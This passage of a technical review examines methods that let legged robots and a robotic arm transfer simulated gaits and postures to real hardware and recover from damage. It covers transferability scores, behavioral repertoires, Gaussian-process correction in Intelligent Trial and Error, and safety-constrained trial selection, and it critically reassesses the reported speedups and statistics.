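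The accounts also differ on the length of a run. A population of 40 over 200 generations requires about 8,000 simulations, while the 200,000 simulations in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* would correspond to 5,000 generations at that population size. The full paper is therefore the better guide for reproducing the result. The difference may not matter much for a controller with two parameters, since even 8,000 simulations are more than enough to map the whole space.

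The short account also omits the diversity objective, leaving only simulated fitness and predicted transferability. The diversity control did the reverse, keeping diversity and dropping transferability. Always testing the most unusual gait partly makes up for the missing objective, but this schedule can only choose from gaits still in the population. The diversity objective therefore probably matters most when good gaits are spread over several distant regions, and less on the real quadruped, whose landscape seemed to have one important peak. The short account ranks the methods in the same order as the full one, but it summarizes the same study, so it is not independent evidence that the simpler version works equally well.

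### From four legs to two

A humanoid is a harder test than the quadruped because it falls more easily. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller* (Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, 2013) applied the transferability approach to DARwIn-OP, a small humanoid robot. Its controller was a central pattern generator, a set of coupled oscillators that produces a walking rhythm with little computation. Such controllers are difficult to tune because a small irregularity in the rhythm can make the robot fall. Oliveira and colleagues measured how well some controllers transferred to the real robot and used the results to learn a model that predicts transferability. They then optimized predicted transferability together with several measures of walking quality computed only in simulation.

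Disparities are harder to predict with the surrogate when the robot can fall. On the quadruped, a small error in friction often only reduces the distance travelled, so gaits that behave alike tend to have similar disparities. With a humanoid, one of two nearly identical gaits may stay upright while the other falls after three steps. A weighted average smooths over this sudden change, so it can give a passing score to a gait that falls if similar gaits stay upright.

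*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* counts the humanoid among the successes of the approach, along with the quadruped and the six-legged robot, and states that none of the three studies needed more than 25 tests on the physical robot. The method therefore needed few physical tests even on a less stable machine, but the test count does not indicate how fast or steadily the humanoid walked. The approach was also limited to learning one behavior at a time. The six-legged robot took about 20 minutes to learn a single gait, so learning one for every direction in which a robot might need to walk would take many hours.

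## How can a whole repertoire be screened with a few dozen robot trials?

A robot does not need a separate evolutionary run for every direction. While an algorithm searches for a gait that walks straight ahead, it simulates and discards many gaits that turn, and some of these would work well for reaching other places. Antoine Cully and Jean-Baptiste Mouret used this observation to build Transferability-based Behavioral Repertoire Evolution (TBR-Evolution), which they described in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot*. It evolves several hundred gaits in a single run, each ending in a different place, and screens them all with 60 transfer tests.

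The robot was a hexapod, a six-legged machine, with three motorized joints per leg. At time t, a joint with amplitude α and phase shift φ moves to the angle

γ(t) = α · tanh(4 · sin(2π(t + φ)))

The hyperbolic tangent flattens the peaks of the sine wave, so each joint holds nearly still for much of its cycle and the robot can steady itself. The third joint of each leg mirrors the second, which keeps the lower leg vertical. A gait therefore takes four numbers per leg, or 24 in all. Each number can take five values, which allows about 6 × 10¹⁶ gaits, too many for a full survey like the quadruped's.

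The behavior descriptor is the gait's endpoint, the position of the robot's center on the floor after three seconds of walking. One run simulated 100 gaits in each of 3,000 generations. Trying all 300,000 on the robot would have taken 250 hours of walking, while the transfer tests took three minutes. (A decade later, *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning* (2023) did learn repertoires directly on a physical quadruped, with the help of a learned model that predicts what each controller will do.)

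### Competing only with neighbors

The algorithm uses NSGA-II to select gaits on three objectives. Each objective compares a gait with its neighbors, the 15 gaits in the population or repertoire whose simulated endpoints are closest to its own.

Novelty is the average distance from the gait's endpoint E(c) to the endpoints of its neighbors:

Novelty(c) = (1/15) · Σⱼ ‖E(c) − E(j)‖, with j running over the neighbors

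The algorithm maximizes this value, which pushes the population toward places that few gaits have reached.

The local quality rank is the number of neighbors with a smaller heading error. Heading matters because the robot is meant to perform several gaits in a row, and each starts in the direction the last one left it facing. A gait that repeats the same leg cycle can't turn and then go straight, so Cully and Mouret aimed for circular arcs, with a straight line as the limiting case. Only one arc leaves the start in the robot's forward-backward direction and passes through a given endpoint. The heading error is the angle between that arc and the robot's body at the end of the walk.

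The local transferability rank works the same way, but counts the neighbors with a smaller predicted endpoint error. This error is the distance between where the robot ends up in simulation and where it ends up in reality. The algorithm minimizes both ranks. A gait with a predicted error of 12 cm has rank 4 if four of its neighbors have smaller predicted errors, and rank 0 if none do.

Ranking gaits locally avoids a bias toward short steps. A gait that barely moves in both simulation and reality can't have a large error, so an objective based on the raw error would fill the population with gaits that stay near the start. With ranks, a gait that travels far is compared only with others that go about as far in the same direction. But a rank doesn't record how large the error is, so if every known gait in some area exploits the simulator, the least bad of them still gets the best possible rank.

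The repertoire algorithm also chooses transfer tests more simply than the single-gait algorithm does. Every 50 generations, it picks a gait at random from the population or the repertoire and runs it on the robot. The novelty objective rewards distance from other gaits' endpoints, whether or not the robot has tested those gaits, so the algorithm doesn't favor testing the kinds of gait for which data are scarce.

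### Predicting endpoint error from leg contacts

As in the earlier experiment on a damaged six-legged robot, the model's input is the simulated pattern of leg contacts. Here x(l, k) is 1 if leg l touches the ground at time step k, and 0 otherwise. A support vector regression with a linear kernel predicts the endpoint error as a weighted sum:

ê(c) = b + Σ w(l, k) · x(l, k)

After each transfer test, the program fits the constant b and the weights w to all the errors measured so far. It uses support vector regression, which ignores small misfits and keeps the weights small. This helps when there are far more inputs than measurements. The motors received a new command every 30 milliseconds. If the simulator recorded contacts equally often, each gait had 600 inputs, and the robot supplied at most 60 measurements for fitting the weights.

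This description of a gait is much richer than the quadruped's three features. For example, it shows a simulated leap as a period when all six legs are off the ground. But it doesn't include how hard a foot presses or whether it slides, so the model can't distinguish a firm grip from a slip with the same timing. The model is also linear, so it can add a penalty for one foot being down at a certain moment, but it can't represent that this foot slips only when the opposite foot is in the air. But unlike the quadruped's weighted average, it can predict an error larger than any measured so far.

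### Which gait keeps its place

A gait enters the repertoire if its novelty is above 10 cm. It can also replace the stored gait with the nearest endpoint, and Cully and Mouret put transferability before quality when deciding whether it does. If the new gait's predicted error is above 5 cm, the algorithm compares only the two gaits' predicted errors and keeps the gait with the smaller one. If the new gait's predicted error is below 5 cm, the algorithm compares heading errors instead.

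Suppose the repertoire holds a gait with a predicted error of 8 cm and a heading error of 6 degrees. A new gait reaches the same place in simulation with a perfect heading, because one foot rebounds too hard from the floor, and its predicted error is 25 cm. Comparing transferability before quality keeps the first gait, whereas the reverse order would replace it with the exploit. The researchers also wanted a fixed priority to stop gaits from replacing each other in a cycle.

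Their pseudocode implements a looser rule than their text describes. A new gait that loses on heading can still win by having a smaller predicted error, even when both gaits are well under 5 cm. For example, gait A might have a predicted error of 3 cm and a heading error of 2 degrees, and gait B 1 cm and 10 degrees. B replaces A because it transfers better, then a later copy of A replaces B because its heading is better, so the two can keep replacing each other. The rule in the text has a different problem if the threshold applies only to the new gait. A new gait with a predicted error of 3 cm would then have to beat an old exploit on heading, and might lose. Applying the threshold to both gaits would solve both problems. A gait that passes would always beat one that fails, two passing gaits would compete on heading, and two failing gaits would compete on predicted error.

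Under either version, a new gait with a predicted error above 5 cm can't replace one that the model predicts will transfer better. Below 5 cm, a better heading is enough, so an exploit can still replace a sound gait if the model badly underestimates the exploit's error. The first gait to reach a new area is also added on novelty alone, even if its predicted error is high, and stays until a better one is found nearby. The predictions also change after every transfer test, so a gait added because of an early, inaccurate prediction may later have a much higher predicted error, when the gait it replaced is already gone.

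### What the hexapod did

Cully and Mouret ran the procedure five times. Each run took about 2.5 hours, including computation. The runs produced a median of 375 gaits (between 352 and 394), and by the end a median of 217 gaits had a predicted error below 15 cm. The robot measured its own movement with a depth camera and mapping software.

To check the repertoire from each run, the researchers divided the floor in front of and behind the robot into 30 areas and tested one gait from each. The median distance between the gaits' actual and simulated endpoints was 13.5 cm, and three quarters of the gaits landed within 20 cm, but every run had outliers that missed by far more. The researchers attribute these outliers to regions where the model predicted transferability poorly.

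The tested areas covered paths between 20 and 60 cm long, so the median error is about two thirds of the shortest path and a little under a quarter of the longest. Cully and Mouret consider this acceptable given the robot's size, its loose joints and the limited precision of the mapping software, which contributes some of the error. A planner that measures the robot's position after each gait before choosing the next could tolerate errors of this size. Performing several gaits in a row without measuring in between would be risky, especially since the transfer tests measured only position. A gait could leave the robot in the right place but facing the wrong way, and a heading error of 20 degrees shifts the end of the next 50 cm path by about 17 cm.

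The 30 gaits from each run are a biased sample of the repertoire, because the researchers chose the gait with the best predicted transferability in each area. The other gaits in the same areas had worse predictions and would probably have had larger errors on average. Choosing the lowest predicted error also favors gaits whose error the model underestimates, which may account for some of the outliers. A random sample of the 375 gaits would have shown the repertoire's typical error, and a random sample of the 217 with predicted errors below 15 cm would have shown how often that prediction is correct.

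The physical hexapod experiment also lacked a repertoire evolved without transfer tests, so it is unclear how much the transferability score contributed to the 13.5 cm result. On the quadruped, gaits evolved in simulation alone provided a baseline of 411 mm for judging the score. The hexapod's flattened joint signal may also have helped, since it was meant to keep the robot stable and stable gaits tend to transfer better.

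### Gaps in the middle and exploits at the sides

The maps of predicted transferability in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* show gaits with a predicted error below 15 cm across most of the floor. They also show patches, some well inside the reachable area, where the algorithm found no gait that it predicted would transfer. The abstract nonetheless states that the repertoire lets the robot reach every point in its reachable space, and Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis repeat this in their later review.

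Cully and Mouret attribute the inner patches to transfer tests that gave the model too little information, and suggest choosing the tests differently or running them more often. Random choice makes such gaps likely. If 2 percent of the available gaits are of a certain kind, 60 random picks will include none of them about 30 percent of the time. Tests of other gaits with similar leg contacts may supply some of the missing information, but early tests help less because they sample a population that has hardly begun to evolve.

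Part of the trouble at the edges comes from the task itself. Distant endpoints are at the limit of what the robot can cover in three seconds, and endpoints close beside it require a very tight curve, which the 24 parameters can't produce. An earlier part of the study ran entirely in simulation with the transferability objective switched off. The researchers report that most of the gaits ending near the robot's sides in that part exploited simulator inaccuracies to make movements that would be impossible in reality.

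This is expected from a search that rewards novelty. If no gait can reach an endpoint on the real robot, any gait that reaches it in simulation must rely on a simulator error, and it has no working gaits to compete with. Exploits should therefore collect in the cells that are hardest to fill. A repertoire that covers more of the descriptor space may contain more exploits, so coverage is a doubtful measure of quality unless it has been confirmed on the robot.

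It is unclear how well TBR-Evolution removes these exploits. The repertoires from the physical experiment left the areas to the robot's sides mostly empty, but so did those from simulation alone, so the gap is not evidence that the transferability score removed the exploits. The 30 test areas were all in front of or behind the robot, within 60 degrees of its long axis, so none covered the sides. The report of exploits therefore rests on the researchers' interpretation of simulated gaits. They gave no count of the exploits and did not test them on the robot.

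The replacement rule thins out the edges for a different reason. A gait near the border can be replaced by a better one slightly closer to the middle, and repeated replacements shrink the area the repertoire covers. In the simulation-only experiment, two versions of novelty search that never replace a stored gait covered a larger area than Cully and Mouret's algorithm, though their gaits had nearly random headings. Replacement near the border could remove exploits, but it removes sound gaits just as readily if they are hard to improve.

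Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, proposed a rule that could better preserve the repertoire's border. It adds a gait if its nearest stored neighbor is farther away than a set distance. Otherwise, the gait may replace that neighbor only if it is also farther than that distance from the second-nearest one and trades novelty against quality well enough. It may be up to 10 percent worse on one if it gains at least as much on the other. In simulation, the rule gave coverage similar to that of a MAP-Elites-style grid. They did not test it on a physical robot or include transferability in it, so preserving the border better might also preserve more gaits that exploit the simulator.

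### Is it 25 times faster?

Cully and Mouret conclude that their method is about 25 times faster than learning each controller separately. For comparison, they used the ordinary transferability approach to learn one gait at a time, aimed at a point 40 cm ahead and 30 cm to the right, and repeated this five times. They chose a target of medium difficulty, harder than walking straight and easier than a U-turn. The error was again the distance between the simulated and the real endpoint:

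| Robot tests per gait, one target at a time | Endpoint error | Difference from the repertoire's 13.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.4 cm | p = 0.12 |
| 8 | 15.6 cm | p = 0.23 |
| 14 | 10.6 cm | p = 0.35 |
| 20 | 4.5 cm | p = 0.06 |

If we count only the 30 gaits that the robot tried from each repertoire, TBR-Evolution used 60/30 = 2 tests per gait. Separate learning needed 8 to 14 tests per gait to get a similar error, so the measured advantage is a factor of 4 to 7. Even this factor is uncertain, because the methods may not be equally accurate. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but with five runs on one target, that is weak evidence of equal accuracy.

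The factor of 25 comes from counting gaits that the robot never tried. The researchers started from the 217 gaits with a predicted error below 15 cm. Since more than half of the tested gaits landed within 15 cm and three quarters within 20 cm, they estimated that 100 to 150 gaits in a repertoire would be usable. Sixty tests would then work out to 0.4 to 0.6 per usable gait. Learning each gait separately takes 8 to 14 tests, or 13 to 35 times as many, and 25 is near the middle of that range.

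The estimate is probably too high, because it applies the success rate of the best-predicted gait in each area to gaits with worse predictions. It also doesn't identify which of the 217 gaits work. Finding out would take 217 further tests, which would bring the number of tests per usable gait to between 1.8 and 2.8, close to the original 2.

Many of the extra gaits also add little, because with a median error of 13.5 cm, two gaits whose simulated endpoints are 3 cm apart don't reliably take the robot to different places. The comparison also puts separate learning at a disadvantage by starting each new target with an empty transferability model. Leg contacts predict endpoint error in the same way whatever the target, so separate learning could reuse tests from one target for the next and need fewer robot tests overall, without a repertoire algorithm.

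The simulation-only experiment, with 40 runs per method, gives a better-supported estimate for the search itself. The researchers compared their algorithm with separate searches for 100 targets, measuring coverage as the average distance from a point on the floor to the nearest endpoint in the repertoire. Their algorithm reached about 3 cm after 100,000 simulations, while the separate searches needed the full million, a factor of ten. By the end of the run, their algorithm was near 2 cm. Separate searches would need about 250 targets and 2.5 million simulations to match that, if the number of simulations grows in proportion to the number of targets, so the factor falls to about 2.5. The separate searches that got closest to their targets also had heading errors above 15 degrees, compared with less than 1.7 for the repertoire. Cully and Demiris give a speedup of at least five for *Behavioral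 repertoire learning in robotics*, Cully and Mouret's earlier version without robot tests.

The saving therefore depends on how many gaits the robot needs and how accurate they must be. For thirty directions at moderate accuracy, it is reasonable to expect a saving of a factor of 4 to 7. For three precise movements, learning each one separately looks better, since the same 60 tests would allow 20 per movement and reduce the error to about 4.5 cm.

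## How does a Gaussian process correct a simulated repertoire?

TBR-Evolution uses all its robot tests while it builds the repertoire, so its predictions describe the robot as it was then. If a leg breaks later, many of the stored gaits stop working. Two related algorithms treat such damage as another reality gap, because the real robot no longer matches the simulation of the intact one. T-Resilience evolves a new gait after the damage. Intelligent Trial and Error (IT&E) prepares a repertoire in advance without robot trials, and corrects it when the robot needs a gait. The correction uses a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives each prediction a mean and an uncertainty.

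### Damage as a reality gap

Koos and colleagues built T-Resilience, a version of the transferability approach, for a damaged six-legged robot that keeps using the simulation of its intact body. A gait that pushes off with a missing leg does well in this simulation but badly on the real robot. This is a simulator exploit, because the gait's high score depends on a leg that no longer exists. A gait that holds the same leg in the air performs roughly as predicted. By learning which gaits transfer, the algorithm steers the search away from gaits that rely on the broken part, without identifying that part.

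Each run evolved 100 gaits for 1,000 generations and used 25 robot tests of three seconds each. Robot experiments took about six of the 20 minutes that a run lasted. The researchers ran the algorithm five times in each of six conditions. For comparison, they used a hand-designed tripod gait, which alternates between two sets of three legs. The robot covered these distances in three seconds:

| Condition | Tripod gait | T-Resilience, median |
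|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 78 cm | about 76 cm |
| Middle leg without power | 26 cm | about 61 cm |
| Front leg shortened | 25 cm | about 45 cm |
| Hind leg missing | 0 cm | about 30 cm |
| Middle leg missing | 15 cm | about 65 cm |
| Middle and front legs missing | 10 cm | about 45 cm |

The researchers also tried the approach of Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, which updates the simulation to match the damaged body before evolving a gait. It found no working gait in any condition tested. Sometimes the updated model had the wrong shape, and even with a good model, the evolved gaits were still subject to the usual differences between simulation and reality.

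T-Resilience did worst when the robot was missing a hind leg, and a simple local search on the robot then came within about 2 cm of its result in the same time. About half of the 25 tests tipped the robot over, and the program ignored them, so the transferability model learned nothing from the gaits that failed worst. Recording each fall as a large error would probably have helped, though Koos and colleagues also point out that a robot without a hind leg balances very differently from the intact one in the simulation.

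### A map built without the robot

T-Resilience restarts its search after every accident. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) searched before the accident instead, by running MAP-Elites on a simulation of an intact hexapod with a 36-parameter controller. The behavior descriptor was the share of time each of the six feet spent on the ground. Each share could take five values (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), so the map had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After 40 million simulations, which took about two weeks on a 16-core computer, about 13,000 cells contained a gait.

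According to *Press material for "Robots that can adapt like animals"*, which accompanied the paper's publication in *Nature* in 2015, one of the elites that evolution found was a robot that flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows. It filled the cell for gaits in which no foot ever touches the ground, which the researchers had expected to stay empty.

This map has had no transfer tests, so nothing has kept exploits out of it, and later robot trials can't recover the sound gaits that those exploits displaced. IT&E relies on the map having enough other cells that some contain working gaits.

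### Correcting the simulated speeds

The map stores a simulated speed m(x) for the gait with descriptor x. IT&E uses these speeds as a simulated prior, the starting mean of the Gaussian process. Suppose that the robot has tried t gaits, with descriptors x₁ to xₜ. Let **y** be the list of their measured speeds and **m** the list of their simulated speeds. The corrected prediction for any gait in the map is

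μ(x) = m(x) + **k**ᵀ **K**⁻¹ (**y** − **m**)

and the variance of that prediction is

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − **k**ᵀ **K**⁻¹ **k**

The vector **k** holds the similarity between x and each tested gait. The matrix **K** holds the similarities among the tested gaits, with a noise variance of 0.001 added to its diagonal. Multiplying by **K**⁻¹ keeps two nearly identical trials from counting as independent evidence.

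Similarity depends only on the distance d between two descriptors. Cully and colleagues calculated it with the Matérn kernel, a bell-shaped function:

k(d) = (1 + √5·d/ρ + 5d²/(3ρ²)) · exp(−√5·d/ρ)

The length scale ρ sets how far a trial's influence reaches. With the paper's value of 0.4, similarity is 1 at distance zero, 0.75 at 0.25, 0.39 at 0.5 and 0.06 at 1. A distance of 0.25 is about one cell of the map, or an increase of 25 percentage points in the share of time one foot spends on the ground.

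With a single trial, the correction is the measured error times the similarity, divided by 1.001 to account for noise. Unlike a disparity, the error is signed, so a gait that is faster on the robot than in simulation raises the predictions for its neighbors. The correction also fades with distance, so IT&E predicts almost exactly the simulated speed for a gait far from all tests. The weighted average in the original transferability approach instead gives such a gait the average of the measured disparities.

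IT&E predicts real performance from a few trials. Mouret and colleagues had advised against this, but in IT&E the simulator models the mechanics, so the Gaussian process only has to learn the simulator's error.

After each trial, the program updates all the predictions and chooses the gait with the highest value of

μ(x) + κ·σ(x), with κ = 0.05

This rule, called the upper confidence bound, uses the exploration weight κ to give a bonus to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. Before any trial, σ is 1 for every gait, so they all get the same bonus of 0.05 m/s. The bonus is small because MAP-Elites has already explored the space in simulation.

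The search stops when the fastest speed measured so far is at least 90 percent of the highest corrected prediction in the map. It also stops after 20 trials, in which case the robot uses the fastest gait it has tried.

### One failed trial

Suppose the map contains three gaits. In simulation, A walks at 0.40 m/s, B at 0.38 m/s and C at 0.36 m/s. B is at a distance of 0.25 from A, and C is at a distance of 1. The robot tries A first and walks at only 0.10 m/s, an error of −0.30 m/s.

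For B, the correction is −0.30 × 0.754/1.001 ≈ −0.23, so its prediction falls to 0.15. For C, it is −0.30 × 0.064/1.001 ≈ −0.02, so its prediction falls only to 0.34. The program now has these values:

| Gait | Simulated speed | Corrected prediction μ | Uncertainty σ | μ + 0.05σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

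The best measured speed is 0.10 m/s, well below 90 percent of 0.34 m/s, so the search continues with C. If C walks at 0.33 m/s, the search ends, because no other gait has a higher predicted speed.

Every gait starts with the same uncertainty, so IT&E always begins with the gait that has the highest simulated speed in the map. This gait is also the most likely to have a large positive simulator error, because selecting for simulated speed favors gaits whose speed the simulator overestimates. IT&E therefore tends to try inflated elites early and uses a robot trial on each one, unless a failed neighbor has already lowered its prediction.

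In the example, B lost most of its predicted speed without a trial. This saved a trial if A failed because a foot rebounded too hard in simulation and B's feet rebound in the same way. But the descriptor only records how long each foot touches the ground. B might grip the floor firmly and walk at 0.37 m/s on the real robot, and the program would still lower its prediction and stop at C without testing B. C may also rely on the same rebound as A but keep its high prediction because its feet spend different amounts of time on the ground than A's.

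The length scale balances these risks. At 0.4, one trial noticeably changes the predictions for about 10 percent of the map, or some 1,300 gaits, compared with about 80 percent at 0.8. In simulations with one leg removed, raising the length scale from 0.1 to 0.8 reduced the median final speed from 0.25 to 0.22 m/s. With values below 0.25, the search rarely finished within 20 trials. Spreading each failure widely therefore reduces speed somewhat but saves many trials, at least in simulation. The code Cully released for the experiment also defaults to 0.4.

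### The hexapod experiments

Cully and colleagues tested the physical hexapod in six conditions, with eight independently built maps and five runs per map, for 240 runs in total. Each trial took about eight seconds, including a five-second walk. The robot estimated its speed with a depth camera. When it flipped over and the camera gave an impossible distance, the program recorded a speed of zero, so a fall counted as evidence against similar gaits.

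| Condition | Tripod gait | IT&E, median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s | 0.26–0.36 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s | 0.18–0.31 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s | 0.18–0.26 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s | 0.17–0.26 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.12–0.24 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s | 0.21–0.33 |

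The undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials, or 24 seconds. In the four damaged conditions, the median was 8 trials, or about a minute. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the 20-trial limit. Another 80 runs gave similar results using maps with a different descriptor, based on how the body tilts and turns.

Tests on the undamaged robot give the cleanest measure of the reality gap. With a leg missing, a gait may fail because of the damage or because of the simulator, and the measured speed doesn't show which. Without damage, the simulated body matches the real one, so only the simulator's ordinary errors remain.

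Those errors were large enough that the middle 90 percent of undamaged runs took 2 to 5 trials, and the search hardly ever stopped after one. The gait with the highest simulated speed therefore nearly always fell more than 10 percent short of the best prediction left in the map. In a separate simulation experiment, the fastest gait in a map reached a median of 0.40 m/s after 20 million simulations. The gaits IT&E finally chose on the real robot reached 0.32 m/s, about 80 percent of that. On the quadruped, gaits evolved in simulation alone covered only 32 percent of their simulated distance.

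The Gaussian process accounts for only part of this difference. A hexapod is more stable than a quadruped, and stable gaits transfer better. The correction is also unlikely to learn a detailed pattern of errors from only three trials. It probably helps mainly by making the robot try a few fast, clearly different gaits and then keep a good one. The final speeds alone don't show how much the correction added, because they don't show how slow the first gaits were.

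For damaged robots, IT&E improved on T-Resilience more in adaptation time than in speed. It took about one minute after the damage instead of 20, although it needed two weeks of computing beforehand. With a middle leg missing, T-Resilience reached 65 cm in three seconds, or about 0.22 m/s, and IT&E reached 0.21 m/s. With a shortened leg, IT&E was clearly faster, at 0.24 m/s against 0.15 m/s. The speed comparison is rough because the robots and controllers differed somewhat.

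A successful correction applies only to the conditions in which the robot made its trials. The press material describes a demonstration for visiting scientists that took place after the university had waxed the laboratory floor. A gait the robot had learned earlier, which the researchers had tested many times, no longer worked at all. They restarted the adaptation, and the robot was walking again a few minutes later.

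The search can also use a repertoire learned on a real robot. In *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with many skills on a real four-legged robot, a Unitree A1, using five hours of its own movement data. They then disabled joints or whole legs and searched the learned skills with the trial-selection method from IT&E. In one case of leg damage, the robot recovered within eight trials. Their method beat the baselines in three of five kinds of real damage, with only two runs for each. Learning on the robot avoids errors from a physics simulator, but a repertoire learned before the damage can still depend on a leg that later fails.

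### Which component does the work?

Comparing versions of IT&E on the physical robot would have taken months and worn it out, so Cully and colleagues made these comparisons in simulation. They removed each of the six legs in turn and ran each version 480 times. These were the median speeds in m/s:

| Version | After 17 trials | After 150 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Full IT&E | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Random choice from the map | 0.21 | 0.26 |
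| Gaussian process on the map, without simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian process on the 36 parameters, without a map | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Most of the benefit comes from having the map. Trying 17 gaits chosen at random from it gave about 80 percent of the speed of full IT&E, because every gait in the map was the best found for its cell. Without the simulated speeds, the Gaussian process did no better than random choice, since 17 trials are too few to learn how speed varies over six dimensions. The two are useful together because the simulated speeds identify promising areas and the Gaussian process rules out those that fail.

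However, the "real" robot in this experiment was the same simulator with a leg removed. The researchers added noise and reduced the measured speeds by 5 percent on average, but the contact physics stayed the same. An elite that gained speed from a foot rebounding too hard would still gain it in the test. The comparison therefore measures how well each version copes with damage and provides almost no evidence about exploits. It also favors the versions that use simulated speeds, because those speeds are more accurate when the test robot has the same physics. On a real robot, the advantage of full IT&E over random choice could be smaller.

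A Gaussian process can sometimes work without a map. Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, tested 75 simulated soft robots after fixing a fifth of their actuators in a neutral position. The search had no repertoire, so it started from the gait that each robot used before the damage and changed only the timing of the actuators. Nine trials improved the worse of two damage cases for 69 of the 75 robots. The version without a map in Cully and colleagues' experiment, which performed poorly, had to start from random settings of 36 parameters, and most such settings hardly move the robot. A known gait can thus replace some of the information in a map, at least in simulation.

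### When the map has no working solution

A Gaussian process can re-rank the stored controllers but can't create new ones. Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016), in *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, state that IT&E assumes some of the controllers that perform well on the intact robot will still work on the damaged one. This assumption held well enough for the hexapod, which had thousands of gaits, but failed in an experiment with a robotic arm.

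The arm had eight joints and moved in a plane. Its task was to drop a ball into a bin, and a run succeeded if the gripper came within 5 cm of the bin's center. The behavior descriptor was the gripper's position. For each position, the map stored the posture that bent the joints most evenly, and it held more than 11,000 postures in total. During adaptation, the program predicted how far from the bin each posture would leave the gripper, and corrected these predictions after each trial.

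Cully and colleagues tried 14 kinds of damage, in which joints were stuck or turned 45 degrees too far, with 15 maps for each. In 12 of the conditions, every run reached the bin, and the median run took fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, only 60 and 80 percent of the runs succeeded within the limit of about 30 trials. The researchers found that the postures needed after the damage were so different from those needed before it that they lay outside the map. (The press material is more optimistic and reports that the arm always found a way to do its task.)

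The paper attributes the failure mainly to the descriptor. Many combinations of joint angles put the gripper in the same place, but the map keeps only one. An arm with faulty joints may need an unevenly bent posture that MAP-Elites rejected because a more even one reached the same position. More trials or a better kernel would not bring that posture back. A descriptor that also recorded the arm's shape could preserve it, but the map would need many more cells.

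Simulator exploits can cause the same failure in a gait repertoire, because the sound gaits they displaced are missing from the map, as the uneven posture was. The robot can discover in one trial that an exploit doesn't work, but it then has to find a good gait in another cell. TBR-Evolution reduces this problem by running its robot tests while it builds the repertoire.

### Avoiding harmful trials

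IT&E tries inflated elites early, and a failed trial can damage a fragile robot as well as waste eight seconds. The upper confidence bound depends only on speed and uncertainty, so the program can choose a gait that slams a leg into the floor. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues added safety limits to the choice of trials. They tested the method on a simulated iCub, a humanoid robot that costs about 250,000 euros, by having it crawl with locked joints.

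They added one dimension to the behavior descriptor for the sum of the contact forces during crawling. The map therefore gave the program a starting prediction of force as well as speed. A separate Gaussian process corrected each of these predictions after every trial. The program then chose the behavior with the highest value of

EI(x) · Πᵢ P(cᵢ(x) ≥ 0)

EI, the expected improvement, is the average amount by which a behavior is predicted to beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Each cᵢ is a safety constraint, met when its value is zero or more, and the product multiplies the probabilities of meeting each constraint. For example, a behavior with an expected improvement of 0.10 m/s and a 20 percent chance of being safe scores 0.02. Another with an expected improvement of 0.05 m/s and a 90 percent chance of being safe scores 0.045, so the program tries that one.

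The methods were compared in four damage conditions, with 30 trials per run. Ordinary IT&E had about 29 unsafe trials in the median run. Treating speed and low force as two separate objectives gave more than 22. The constrained method had fewer than 10 in three conditions and 14 in the other. It also found faster safe crawling than ordinary IT&E in all four conditions, although the difference was not statistically significant in one.

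These numbers depend on the force limit, which the researchers chose after preliminary experiments. Nearly every fast behavior in the map exceeded it, so ordinary IT&E could hardly avoid unsafe trials. The method reduces harmful trials but doesn't rule them out, because the program has to learn from violations where the damaged robot differs from the intact one. On a physical iCub, the simulated forces would also contain errors, since simulators compute contact poorly. A force limit could still remove some exploits as a side effect, because a simulated robot that gains speed from a violent collision may also show an extreme contact force.

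Another cautious approach is to subtract the uncertainty from the prediction instead of adding it. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) compared such a rule with a Gaussian process modeled on IT&E in 108 tasks with a simulated hexapod. Both methods chose from the same 24 gaits and ran up to ten trials of 1.5 seconds or less. The robot then walked for three seconds with the chosen gait. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, the cautious method scored 0.106 higher on average, and its share of nearly useless final walks was 28 percentage points lower.

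Among other differences from the baseline, Kim's method had learned from simulations of damaged robots and of longer walks. In a smaller test, removing only the uncertainty penalty reduced final quality by 0.068, so the penalty seems to account for part of the improvement, though the test conditions overlapped with those used to train the model. Kim's simulated robot also started each trial wherever the last one had left it, so a bad trial could spoil the next. Adding a bonus for uncertainty makes more sense when a failed trial wastes only a few seconds and someone puts the robot back on its feet.

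## How can a robot correct its repertoire without being reset between trials?

Every IT&E trial begins at the same starting position, so someone has to carry the robot back after each one. This is easy in a laboratory, but people often send robots to places too dangerous for humans. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* cites the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, where people had to rescue many of the machines after hardware failures. One team's humanoid ran for hours, or at most days, between failures. IT&E also chooses its trials without considering the surroundings, so a damaged robot facing a wall might test a gait that takes it into the wall.

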